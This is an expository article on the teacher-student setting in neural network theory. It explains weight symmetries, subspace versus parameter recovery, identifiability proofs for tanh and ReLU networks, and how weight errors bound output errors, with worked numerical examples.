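# The teacher-student setting for neural networks: what recovering the teacher's parameters does and does not guarantee

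## The teacher-student setting and what it means to recover a teacher

The teacher-student setting is a way to study how neural networks learn. A researcher fixes one network, the teacher, and uses its outputs to label a training set. The researcher then trains a second network, the student, on those labels to match the teacher's outputs as closely as it can. Because the researcher chose the teacher, they can compute the correct output for any input, and they know one set of parameters that produces those outputs. Theorists have used the setting since the late 1980s, and it remains a common abstract model of learning.

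Most of the work concerns networks with one hidden layer. Such a network takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Each of the m terms is a hidden unit. A unit multiplies each input number by a weight, sums the products to get the dot product w·x, adds a constant b called the bias, and applies a fixed function σ called the activation. The output weight a then scales the result. The three activations that matter most here are ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, tanh, which is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and the sign function, which outputs only +1 or −1. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the training data. The function that one hidden unit computes is called a feature.

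Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, ran a simple version of the procedure. They sampled a teacher with 2 to 16 hidden units and a large set of inputs, and recorded the teacher's output for each input. They then trained a student, starting from random parameters, to reduce the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs. They repeated the training from many random starts for every teacher, and counted a run as a success when the mean squared difference fell below 10⁻¹⁸, which is effectively zero.

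That check uses only outputs on the training data. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) also measured the generalisation error and the overlap between each student unit and each teacher unit. The generalisation error is half the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, averaged over the whole distribution of inputs, so it covers inputs the student never trained on. The overlap is the dot product of the two units' input weights, divided by the input dimension. A large overlap means that the two units respond to nearly the same direction in the input.

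With ordinary data, such as a collection of photographs to be sorted, we rarely know the smallest network that would solve the task or what its weights would be, so when a network does badly, the cause could be its size, the data or the training. A planted teacher tells us what size is sufficient. If the teacher has four hidden units, four are enough, and four is also the minimum unless the teacher contains redundant units. A task is realisable when some setting of the student's parameters solves it exactly, and giving both networks the same architecture guarantees this. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) relies on this guarantee, because a copy of the teacher's weights and biases is always an optimal solution. Researchers can also make the student larger than the teacher by a known amount. Goldt and colleagues prefer to call a student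 overparameterised when it has more hidden units than its teacher, instead of using the usual comparison between the number of parameters and the number of training examples.

This control makes the setting less realistic. Teachers usually have random weights, and inputs usually have no structure. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, describes structureless inputs as in a sense a worst case, since the labels then carry all the information about the rule, whereas real classes tend to form visible clusters. Sandbrink and colleagues object to the random weights because trained networks have richer structure and because the standard setup hides how much harder some teachers are to match than others. A result from this setting is therefore about one family of teachers and one distribution of inputs. Knowledge distillation, which trains a small network on the outputs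 of a large one, also has a teacher and a student, but its teacher was itself trained on real data.

### Origins in the physics of learning

The teacher-student setting came out of statistical physics. In the 1980s, physicists applied the mathematics of disordered magnets to neural networks, and Elizabeth Gardner used it to calculate the volume of weight settings with which a simple network can do a given task. In the basic version, the network was a perceptron, a single sign unit, and the labels were random, so there was no rule to learn. The calculation shows that a perceptron with N weights can fit about 2N random labels, as Kinzel (1997) explains in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*. A 1989 paper by Gardner and Bernard Derrida considered both this problem and a new one, in which a second perceptron with planted weights supplies the labels. Aubin (2021), in *Mean-field methods and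 algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, traces both problems to that paper, and *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still cites it for the basic definition. The abstract of a Bell Labs paper, *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989), describes the same change, from "randomly defined rules" to a rule set by a "reference perceptron".

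With a teacher defining the rule, physicists could ask how many examples a student needs to learn it, and in some cases they found a sharp threshold. Kinzel reviews the case in which every weight must be +1 or −1 and training is very noisy. The typical student agrees with the teacher only in part until the number of examples per weight, divided by the noise level, exceeds 1.69. Above that value, the most probable student is an exact copy. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) covers both such realisable rules and unrealisable ones, which no student of the given architecture can reproduce. The field peaked around then. According to *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), it had little influence on people who built learning systems or on mainstream theorists, who wanted guarantees that hold for any distribution of inputs. Interest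 returned with deep learning. For example, Goldt and colleagues rigorously proved equations for the course of training that physicists had derived heuristically in the 1990s.

Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, define the teacher-student scenario without reference to neural networks. The teacher draws hidden values from a probability distribution and generates data from them, and the student must infer those values from the data and any information it is given about the distributions. In their simplest example, the teacher draws a value for the acceleration of gravity, computes a falling object's heights at several times, and adds measurement noise. The student must then recover the acceleration. In this physicists' version, the goal is to infer the hidden values and predicting new heights is a by-product, whereas a machine-learning engineer normally cares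 more about prediction. A student network can succeed by either standard, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from the difference between them.

### Different parameters, same function

Comparing parameters takes some care, because several settings of the parameters can compute exactly the same function. A change of parameters that leaves the function as it was is a symmetry. Three kinds are standard, and a small network shows all of them. Take two inputs and two hidden units:

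| | Input weights | Bias | Output weight |
|--|--|--|--|
| Unit A | (1, 2) | −1 | 3 |
| Unit B | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 |

On the input (1, 1), unit A computes 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 before the activation and unit B computes 2 − 1 + 2 = 3. ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged, so the output is 3 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 3.

**Reordering.** Listing unit B before unit A changes the sum to −3 + 6, which is still 3. The output is the same on every input, for any activation, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. But comparing parameters position by position makes the two networks look far apart. The distance between their lists of eight parameters is about 8.4, while a network with all eight parameters set to zero, which always outputs zero, is only 5 away from the original.

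Rescaling a ReLU unit means multiplying its input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number. This leaves the unit's contribution unchanged because scaling ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. Rescaling unit A by 2 gives input weights (2, 4), bias −2 and output weight 1.5. Before the activation it computes 4, and it contributes 1.5 × 4 = 6, as before. Rescaling unit B by 1/2 gives input weights (1, −0.5), bias 1 and output weight −2, and it contributes −2 × 1.5 = −3. The total is again 3. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that the logistic function and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, do not allow any rescaling.

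**Sign flips.** If tanh replaces ReLU, the output on (1, 1) becomes 3 × tanh(2) − tanh(3), or about 1.90. Reversing every sign in unit A gives it input weights (−1, −2), bias 1 and output weight −3. Its contribution is then −3 × tanh(−2), which equals 3 × tanh(2), so the output stays the same. This holds for any odd activation, meaning one for which σ(−z) = −σ(z). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) credits the tanh case to work by Chen and colleagues in 1993.

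The number of parameter settings that give the same function grows quickly with layer width. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts n! orderings for a layer of n hidden units and, with ReLU, one free positive scale per unit. A layer of ten tanh units has 10! orderings and 2¹⁰ choices of sign, so about 3.7 billion parameter settings give the same function.

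So the most anyone can ask of a student is parameter recovery, meaning that its parameters equal the teacher's up to these symmetries. Parameters are identifiable if the network's function determines them, apart from the standard symmetries. According to *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), a unit's input-weight vector is fully identifiable when the activation has no symmetry of its own, identifiable up to sign for activations such as tanh, and up to a positive scale for ReLU. In practice, researchers have to pair the units before they compare them. Sandbrink and colleagues, for instance, measure how similar a student is to its teacher at the start of training by taking the best total similarity over all pairings of student units with teacher units. ReLU networks and oversized networks have further redundancies that no pairing removes.

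### Three ways to succeed

Parameter recovery is the strictest standard. A looser one is subspace recovery, which requires only that the student's input weights span the same space as the teacher's. Individual student units need not line up with individual teacher units. For example, if a teacher has three hidden units and a hundred inputs, its output depends on the input x only through w₁·x, w₂·x and w₃·x, so the student's input weights need to span the three-dimensional space spanned by w₁, w₂ and w₃.

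Statisticians call functions of this sort multi-index models, and *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) treats estimating the relevant subspace as a form of feature learning. It also states that the smallest subspace that accounts for the function is unique under mild conditions on the inputs, for instance that the region they come from is open and convex. Recovering this subspace is informative only when the teacher has fewer units than inputs. Sixteen random teacher weight vectors in a four-dimensional input space span the whole space, and so do the weights of almost any student.

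The last standard, matching the function, ignores the network's internals and requires only that the student's output equal the teacher's on every possible input. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) calls the set of all student parameters that meet this standard the teacher-equivalent set. The set of parameters that fit the training examples is larger, but it approaches the teacher-equivalent set as the number of examples goes to infinity.

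A small example pulls these standards apart. Let the activation be the square, σ(z) = z², and let the teacher be

f(x) = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²,

where w₁ and w₂ are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and stand at right angles. Take w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 0), so that f(x) = x₁² + x₂² and the third input plays no part. Now rotate both vectors by 45 degrees within their plane, to (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, and use these as the student's weights. On the input (3, 1, 0) the teacher outputs 9 + 1 = 10. The student's units compute 4/√2 and 2/√2, whose squares are 8 and 2, and the output is 10 again. Any other input or angle gives the same agreement, because f(x) is the squared length of the shadow that x casts on the plane, and that length does not depend on which pair of perpendicular axes one uses to measure it.

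The student therefore has the right subspace and the right function, but its parameters are still wrong. Each of its units has an overlap of about 0.71 with one teacher unit and about ±0.71 with the other, and no reordering or change of sign will turn one network into the other. More data would not help, since the two networks agree on every input. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (Waber, Piccolo and colleagues, 2026) takes this known obstacle into account in analysing teachers whose hidden directions are shifted copies of one another. For activations built from polynomial terms of degree three and higher, the target is for some student unit to align with a single teacher direction. For the purely quadratic activation, single directions are in general not identifiable, so the target is for a student unit's weights to lie partly in the teacher's subspace. Both targets are forms of weak recovery,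 which requires only a fixed degree of alignment, possibly far short of a match.

After a slight change to the teacher, the student's outputs no longer match the teacher's either. If the first teacher unit and the first student unit both have an output weight of 2, the teacher computes 2x₁² + x₂². On (3, 1, 0) the teacher outputs 19 and the rotated student outputs 18. Over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average squared difference is 2, while the variance of the teacher's output is 10. The student's weights still span the same plane as the teacher's, so recovering the subspace does not guarantee recovering the function.

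### The case where one number is enough

These distinctions nearly vanish in the simplest teacher-student problem, where teacher and student are each a single sign unit with no bias. The teacher outputs the sign of w*·x and the student outputs the sign of w·x. Only the directions of the weight vectors affect the outputs, so both vectors can be scaled to the same standard length. The overlap R is then the cosine of the angle θ between them. Since the outputs are always +1 or −1, the natural measure of generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which the two units disagree.

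Picture the plane that contains both weight vectors. Each unit splits this plane in two along the line perpendicular to its own weights, with +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The two lines cross at the angle θ, and the units disagree exactly on the inputs whose shadow on the plane falls between the lines, in two opposite wedges that are each θ wide. If the inputs are isotropic, which means that they favour no direction, the shadow is equally likely to point anywhere in the full turn of 2π. The chance of disagreement is then 2θ/2π, or

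error = arccos(R)/π.

Biehl derives the same formula from the central limit theorem. The quantities w·x and w*·x are sums of many independent terms, so they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation R, and the formula is the probability that they have opposite signs. This longer derivation shows that the individual inputs need not be normally distributed, as long as they are numerous and independent, with mean zero and equal variance.

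At R = 0 the student is guessing and misclassifies half of new inputs. A high overlap overstates the student's accuracy, since R = 0.9 still leaves about 14% of new inputs misclassified and R = 0.99 leaves about 4.5%. The error falls roughly as the square root of 1 − R, so reducing it by another factor of ten, to 0.45%, takes an overlap of 0.9999.

Under the formula's assumptions, the overlap alone determines the generalisation error, and the overlap can be calculated from the error. But a student with R = 0.99 is wrong on every input in the two wedges, so its error would be 100% if new inputs came only from there. This is the simplest form of out-of-distribution error, the error on inputs from a different distribution than the one used in training. A single overlap can also be misleading when the networks have more hidden units. With four units each, there are sixteen overlaps between student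 and teacher, and in the analysis of Goldt and colleagues the generalisation error also depends on the overlaps within each network and on the output weights. For example, an overlap of 0.71 between two sign units comes with an error of 25%, but in the sum of two squares it came with no error.

The intuition from the single unit is nonetheless still used for other networks. Thériault's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025), treats similarity between the student's and teacher's weights as a good indication of the student's performance in Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines, two families of network that store or generate patterns. Whether the same holds for the layered networks described here depends on the conditions and on whether one infers performance from similarity or similarity from performance.

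A student whose parameters equal the teacher's up to symmetries has the teacher's subspace and gives the teacher's output on every input, including inputs unlike any in the training set. The converse fails for sums of squares and needs a proof for other activations. Training on finite data usually doesn't achieve exact equality, so it also matters how large an output error a small error in the weights can cause, and how far apart the weights can be when the outputs almost agree. Even when a solution exists, training may seldom reach it. The question is which of the three kinds of success, in the parameters, the subspace or the function, implies which of the others, and for what activations, network sizes, inputs and training methods.

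## Proofs about when a network's outputs determine its weights

If a student matches the teacher's output on every possible input, any ambiguity that remains about the teacher's parameters can't be resolved from outputs alone. Since the early 1990s, mathematicians have worked out when such a student must also have the teacher's parameters, up to the standard symmetries. The answer depends mostly on the activation. With tanh units, the parameters must match except in networks with redundant units. With ReLU units, they must match in almost all networks with one hidden layer, but only for some ranges of weights in deeper networks.

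### Tanh networks

Héctor Sussmann proved the main result for one hidden layer in 1992. His networks add up tanh units and then add a constant d, the output bias. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, builds on this result and lists the four conditions that make a network reducible. A network is reducible if at least one of them holds:

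- a unit has an output weight of zero
- a unit's input weights are all zero, so that it computes a constant
- two units have the same input weights and the same bias
- two units have exactly opposite input weights and exactly opposite biases

In each case, a network with one unit fewer computes the same function. For example, 2 tanh(x + 1) + 3 tanh(−x − 1) equals −tanh(x + 1). Sussmann proved the converse, so no smaller network computes the same function as an irreducible one. He also proved that two irreducible networks with the same function can differ only in the order of their units and in sign flips. If a student has the same number of units as an irreducible teacher and matches its function exactly, the student must also be irreducible, because otherwise a smaller network would compute the teacher's function. The student has therefore recovered the teacher's parameters, up to unit order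 and sign flips.

The argument uses the fact that if no tanh unit in a set is constant and no two are equal or opposite, a weighted sum of them can be constant only if every weight is zero. If a student matches the teacher on every input, the difference between the two networks is a weighted sum of all their units that equals zero everywhere. A teacher unit with no equal or opposite partner in the student would then need an output weight of zero, which an irreducible teacher cannot have. Every teacher unit therefore has a partner, and once the units are paired, the output weights must agree as well.

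One way to see why tanh units have this property is to allow complex inputs. On real inputs tanh stays between −1 and 1, but it goes to infinity at the imaginary numbers iπ/2, 3iπ/2, 5iπ/2 and so on, and at their mirror images below the real line. A unit tanh(wx + b) with positive w therefore first goes to infinity at

x = −b/w + iπ/(2w),

and this point is closer to the real line when w is larger. Flip signs so that every w is positive, and pick a unit with the largest w. Units with a smaller w don't go to infinity that close to the real line. Units with the same w and a different bias do so at a different horizontal position. Nothing in the sum can cancel the infinity, so the weight of this unit must be zero. Remove the unit and repeat the argument until none are left.

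These points also determine the weights. The unit 5 tanh(2x − 3) first goes to infinity at about 1.5 + 0.785i. The height gives w = π/(2 × 0.785) = 2, and the horizontal position gives b = −2 × 1.5 = −3. The output weight follows from how fast the unit grows near the point. With several inputs, the same argument works along a suitably chosen straight line through the input space. The argument needs only real inputs because tanh is analytic, so its values on any short interval fix its values everywhere else. For tanh, exact agreement on a small region of the input space is therefore enough, which is not true of ReLU.

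Charles Fefferman extended the result to deep tanh networks in 1994. Under certain conditions on the weights, the outputs determine the number of layers and units as well as the parameters. Verner Vlačić and Helmut Bölcskei later covered tanh networks of any architecture. According to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026), all the redundancy in these networks comes from reordering units and from the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t).

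Sussmann's uniqueness result excludes reducible networks. A teacher with randomly drawn weights is irreducible with probability one, because each of the four conditions for reducibility requires an exact equation between weights. But training doesn't draw weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts argues that it may favour reducible networks because they are simple solutions. The result also doesn't apply to any student that has more units than the teacher and matches it exactly. Such a student is reducible, since the smaller teacher computes the same function.

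### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

The argument for tanh fails for ReLU units, because a sum of ReLU units can be a straight line without every weight being zero:

σ(z) − σ(−z) = z

for every number z. If z is positive, the first term is z and the second is zero. If z is negative, the first term is zero and subtracting the second gives z again. So reversing all the signs in a unit's input weights and bias changes the unit's output by a linear function of the input. When several units are reversed at once, these linear functions can add up to a constant, which the output bias then absorbs.

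Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three hidden units:

Network A: σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6

Network B: σ(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10

Each unit of B is a unit of A with its signs reversed. Subtracting B from A and applying the identity to each pair leaves

(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) − 6 + 10 = 0.

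The inputs cancel because A's three weight vectors, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), add up to zero. The biases add up to −4, and the difference in output bias offsets this sum.

| Input | Units of A | Output of A | Units of B | Output of B |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | −6 | 2, 1, 1 | −6 |
| (3, 1) | 2, 0, 0 | −4 | 0, 4, 2 | −4 |
| (−3, 0) | 0, 2, 0 | −4 | 5, 0, 1 | −4 |

On the input (0, 0), all of A's hidden units are off and all of B's are on. If A is the teacher and B the student, the student makes no error on any input, yet none of its hidden units computes the same feature as any of the teacher's. Neither network has a redundant unit, and rescaling can't turn one into the other because it never reverses a sign.

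A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces that meet along folds. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit makes a straight fold where w·x + b = 0. In the example, the folds are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 2, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −1. A function with three folds in different directions needs at least three units. The function determines where each fold lies and how much the slope changes across it. But a fold looks the same whichever side the unit is active on. Switching sides changes the function only by a linear term, which other units can offset.

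Ramakrishnan proves that this is the only extra kind of symmetry in these networks, beyond the standard ones and the redundancies from units with zero weights or shared folds. He also gives conditions that rule it out. A network with a single output is identifiable if all its output weights are nonzero, no two units share a fold, and no selection of the vectors aw (output weight times input weights) can be added or subtracted to give zero. Each condition fails only if the weights satisfy one of finitely many exact equations, so almost all parameter settings are identifiable, and a teacher with random weights is identifiable with probability one. Hand-built teachers are more likely to violate a condition. For instance, three units with equal output weights and equally long weight vectors 120 degrees apart fail the last one.

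### Deeper ReLU networks

In a network with two hidden layers, each second-layer unit receives the outputs of the first layer, which change slope at every first-layer fold. So a second-layer fold bends where it crosses a first-layer fold, while the first-layer fold continues straight. Anyone who knows the function can use these bends to tell which layer each fold belongs to. In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this to reconstruct a network from its function. Their procedure requires every unit's fold to cross the fold of every unit in the neighbouring layers, and every fold to remain visible in the output.

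Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out that "unique" can mean several things in this literature. Rolnick and Kording's procedure establishes uniqueness only among networks that meet the same conditions on folds, so a network that violates them might still compute the same function. A stronger result would show uniqueness among all generic networks, which excludes only networks with exact coincidences, such as three first-layer folds meeting at one point in a two-dimensional input space. Full identifiability requires uniqueness among all parameter settings.

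In 2020, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved uniqueness among generic networks for some open set of parameters when the layers never get wider from input to output and the input and hidden layers have at least two units. In 2023, Elisenda Grigsby, Kathryn Lindsey and Rolnick used the reconstruction procedure to cover networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Their work had gaps. Ramakrishnan notes that Network A above meets the conditions of one of their lemmas but isn't identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar also observe that in the 2023 construction a later layer can be switched off exactly where two earlier folds cross, which makes the crossing invisible in the output.

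Together, the two results still left out many ordinary network shapes. For example, a network with 10 inputs, hidden layers of 5 and 20 units, and one output is too narrow at the start for the 2023 result and widens too much for the 2020 one. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers each have at least two units has an open set of parameters that are identifiable among all settings.

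They build a network one layer at a time. In a chosen region of the input space, the folds of each layer are almost parallel and don't cross each other, while the next layer's folds cross all of them. Every layer has at least one active unit at each point of the region, so no later layer hides an earlier fold. These properties survive small changes to the weights, so they hold for an open set of weights. Next, they show that any generic network with the same function must have the same pattern of folds, so the reconstruction procedure applies to it too. Their definition of generic rules out cancellations like the one in network A. Finally, they exclude non-generic networks by counting dimensions. Such networks satisfy extra equations, and the functions they compute form a set of lower dimension, which cannot cover the open set.

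The proof also gives the functional dimension, which is the largest number of independent ways that small parameter changes can change the function. For these architectures, it equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. The network with layers of 10, 5, 20 and 1 has 170 weights and 26 biases, or 196 parameters. Its 25 hidden units each have one free scale, so its functional dimension is 171. The functional dimension is a maximum over all parameter settings, so the number of independent ways can be lower at particular settings.

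### Why an open set is not almost all

The word "most" in the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper refers to architectures. An open set of identifiable parameter settings may still be a small part of all settings, just as the numbers between 0 and 0.001 are an open set but make up only a thousandth of the numbers between 0 and 1. This is not a problem for polynomial activations, because if one generic setting is identifiable, all of them are. That is not true for ReLU, and Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set as an open problem.

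A calculation shows that the remainder isn't always small. A second-layer unit receives only the outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative. If all its input weights and its bias are negative, it is off on every input. Such a unit is dead, and a network that contains one isn't identifiable, because changing the unit's output weights has no effect. Suppose each weight and bias is independently positive or negative with equal probability. With two units in the first hidden layer, a second-layer unit is dead in this way with probability 1/8. A second layer of four units then contains at least one dead unit with probability 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41%. If both layers have ten units, the probability falls to about 0.5%. So for narrow networks, a random teacher is often not identifiable.

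Dead units make a network larger than it needs to be, so one might hope that minimal networks, which no smaller version of the same architecture can replace, are always identifiable. That is true of tanh networks with one hidden layer, but Grillo and Montúfar prove that it is false for deep ReLU networks. Take two units in the second hidden layer with positive weights and biases. If h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the first hidden layer, the two units might compute

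p = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 and q = h₁ + 3h₂ + 1.

Suppose two hidden units compute p and q, which are both positive on every input, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Replace the first unit with one that computes p + tq, for any t close to zero. Wherever the output layer used p, it can use the new unit's output minus tq, and the network's function stays the same. If the network has several outputs that use p and q in different proportions, a single unit can't replace both.

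In Grillo and Montúfar's construction, which needs at least four units in the last hidden layer and at least two outputs, this freedom has two dimensions, not counting rescaling. The resulting functions therefore form a set two dimensions smaller than the architecture's full range. Removing a unit lowers the dimension of the range by at least three, so a smaller network cannot produce most of these functions. The same architecture has an open set of identifiable parameters and another of parameters that are minimal but not identifiable, and a teacher drawn at random can come from either with positive probability.

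Some ambiguities arise only when layers combine. A first-layer fold can disappear from the output if every second-layer unit is off along it. A chain of two units with one input is enough to show this:

σ(σ(x + t) − 1 − t) = σ(x − 1) for every t above −1.

The first unit folds at x = −t, where the second unit is off, so the bias t can vary freely while the second unit compensates. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study such hidden folds in networks with two hidden layers. They show that if some second-layer unit is active at even one point of a first-layer fold, then every generic network of the same architecture that computes the same function has that fold in its first layer. They also construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network is not, so checking a teacher layer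 by layer doesn't establish that it is identifiable. For a narrower class, called bottleneck networks, they describe all the generic networks that compute a given function, which gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two networks are equivalent.

Zhang and Bölcskei take a different approach. Instead of asking which networks are identifiable, they ask for a list of moves that connects any two networks with the same function. Reordering and rescaling are clearly not enough, and neither is any set of moves confined to one layer, because networks of different depth can agree:

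σ(1 − σ(1 − x)) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1).

The left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one. Both equal 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

Zhang and Bölcskei take their list of moves from Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. In this logic "not x" is 1 − x, a form of "or" is min(1, x + y), and a form of "and" is max(0, x + y − 1). The last is the ReLU unit σ(x + y − 1). Earlier work showed that ReLU networks with whole-number weights and biases, when their inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1, compute the same functions as the formulas of this logic. C. C. Chang proved that the logic's axioms can turn any formula into any other with the same truth values in finitely many steps. Zhang and Bölcskei translate each network into a formula that keeps its layered structure, then apply Chang's theorem. So two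 networks compute the same function exactly when finitely many applications of the axioms turn one network's formula into the other's. With additional axioms, the result extends to real weights and any bounded box of inputs, provided that the networks meet a mild non-degeneracy condition. This explains every case in which two such networks compute the same function on the box, but it leaves open how common those cases are among random or trained networks.

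### Students larger than the teacher

A student with more units than its teacher has surplus units even when it fits perfectly. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, we can say exactly what those units do. Consider the teacher

f(x) = 1 + 2 tanh(x + 1) − 3 tanh(2x − 1)

and a student with six units and an output bias of 1 − 2 tanh(0.5), or about 0.076:

| Student unit | Output weight | Input weight | Bias | Group |
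|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | duplicates of tanh(x + 1) |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | duplicates of tanh(x + 1) |
| 3 | −3 | 2 | −1 | copy of tanh(2x − 1) |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | cancelling |
| 5 | −4 | 3 | 0.5 | cancelling |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | constant |

The two networks agree on every input. At x = 1, for example, both output about 0.643. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that reduces any such student to a standard form. Unit 2 has the same input weight and bias as unit 1 with the signs reversed, so the algorithm merges the two into one unit with output weight 5 − 3 = 2. Units 4 and 5 have the same input weight and bias, and their output weights add up to zero, so the algorithm removes both. Unit 6 always outputs tanh(0.5), so its contribution moves into the output bias, which becomes 1, and the remaining network is the teacher. The algorithm then flips signs to make the input weights positive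 and sorts the units, so that every network with the same function ends in the same form.

By running the algorithm in reverse, Farrugia-Roberts obtains every student that matches a given teacher. Each of its units belongs to one of three kinds of group:

- Duplicate groups share a teacher unit's input weights and bias, up to sign, and their output weights add up to the teacher's after allowing for the signs.
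- The units in a cancelling group share input weights and a bias with each other, which may be any values at all, and their output weights add up to zero.
- Units with zero input weights form a constant group, and together with the student's output bias they produce the teacher's output bias.

Berfin Şimşek and colleagues had reached a similar catalogue in 2021 by starting with a minimal network and asking how one can add units without changing its function. Martinelli and colleagues used such a catalogue in the Expand-and-Cluster algorithm.

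In the example, the student's 19 parameters can vary along six dimensions without changing its function. The output weights of units 1 and 2 can vary as long as their difference stays at 2, which gives one dimension. Units 4 and 5 can take any common input weight and bias and any opposite output weights, which adds three. Unit 6 adds two, because its bias and output weight can vary while the output bias compensates. By contrast, a two-unit student has only eight exact solutions (two orders times four choices of sign), all isolated points. Farrugia-Roberts proves that any two exact solutions of an oversized student can be joined by a path along which the function stays the same. If half of the student's units are enough to represent the function, as they are here, the path needs at most seven straight segments.

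So an exact match still guarantees that every tanh unit of an irreducible teacher appears in the student. But the student may also contain units that cancel each other and have nothing to do with the teacher. When the networks have many inputs, these units can point in any direction, so the student's input weights can span a larger space than the teacher's. Strictly speaking, even subspace recovery then fails until one removes the cancelling units.

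With ReLU units the catalogue has a fourth entry, the linear group, made of units that together produce a linear function. By Ramakrishnan's results, once one has merged duplicates and removed zero and constant units, the only way for the remaining units to do this is in opposite pairs such as σ(z) − σ(−z). These groups weaken the guarantee. Take the simplest possible teacher, σ(x), and the student

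σ(−x) + σ(x + 3) − σ(−x − 3) − 3.

The middle two terms add up to x + 3, so the student computes σ(−x) + x, which equals σ(x) on every input. But no student unit computes σ(x) or a multiple of it. One student unit has the teacher's fold at x = 0, but it is active on the opposite side. A student the same size as the teacher can't match it this way, because the teacher is identifiable. In general, if an oversized ReLU student exactly matches a teacher whose units have distinct folds, the student must reproduce every fold, but its units need not be active on the same side as the teacher's.

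The catalogue assumes a single hidden layer and an activation whose redundancies are known. Some activations allow far more freedom than duplicates and cancelling pairs, as the sums of squares showed. The catalogue also assumes that the student matches the teacher on every input, but in an experiment the student is trained on finitely many. Ten training examples give ten equations for the example student's 19 parameters, so some settings will generally fit all ten and differ from the teacher on other inputs. Grillo and Montúfar leave identifiability from finite data as an open question.

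These uniqueness proofs also require the error to be exactly zero, so they don't cover even the successful runs of Sandbrink and colleagues. Small errors need a different kind of proof. The theorems apply to any student with zero error, however its weights were found. If gradient descent stops at a nonzero error, they give no information about the student's weights.

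## Proofs linking errors in the weights to errors in the outputs

Small errors in a student's weights cause only bounded errors in its outputs, although the bound grows with the size of the input. Small output errors do not, in general, guarantee small weight errors, but several theorems bound the weight errors under extra conditions on the size of the weights, the inputs that the data cover and the point at which training stops.

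### From weights to outputs

A student that recovers the teacher's parameters exactly, up to symmetries, has the same output as the teacher on every input, including those outside the training distribution. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) includes a proof of this well-known fact for ReLU networks of any depth.

For approximate recovery, take a teacher f* and a student f with one hidden layer each, and pair their units. Suppose that the output weights aᵢ and the biases bᵢ already agree, so that only the input weights differ, wᵢ in the student and wᵢ* in the teacher. Suppose also that the activation is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than its input does. ReLU and tanh both have this property. Then, for any input x,

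|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ Σ |aᵢ| |σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) − σ(wᵢ*·x + bᵢ)|

≤ Σ |aᵢ| |(wᵢ − wᵢ*)·x|

≤ Σ |aᵢ| ‖wᵢ − wᵢ*‖ ‖x‖,

where Σ adds over the hidden units and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The first line holds because, at worst, the errors of the units all add up. The second line uses the Lipschitz property, and the biases cancel. The third holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths.

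With ten units, output weights of 1 and weight errors of length 0.01, the sum is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The output error is therefore at most 0.1 on an input of length 1, but it can be as large as 10 on an input of length 100. A ReLU student reaches this limit only if all ten units are active and all ten weight errors point along x. If the weight errors point in independent random directions in a 100-dimensional input space, each has only a small component along x, and their effects on the output partly cancel. The typical output error on an input of length 100 is then about 0.3, even with every unit active.

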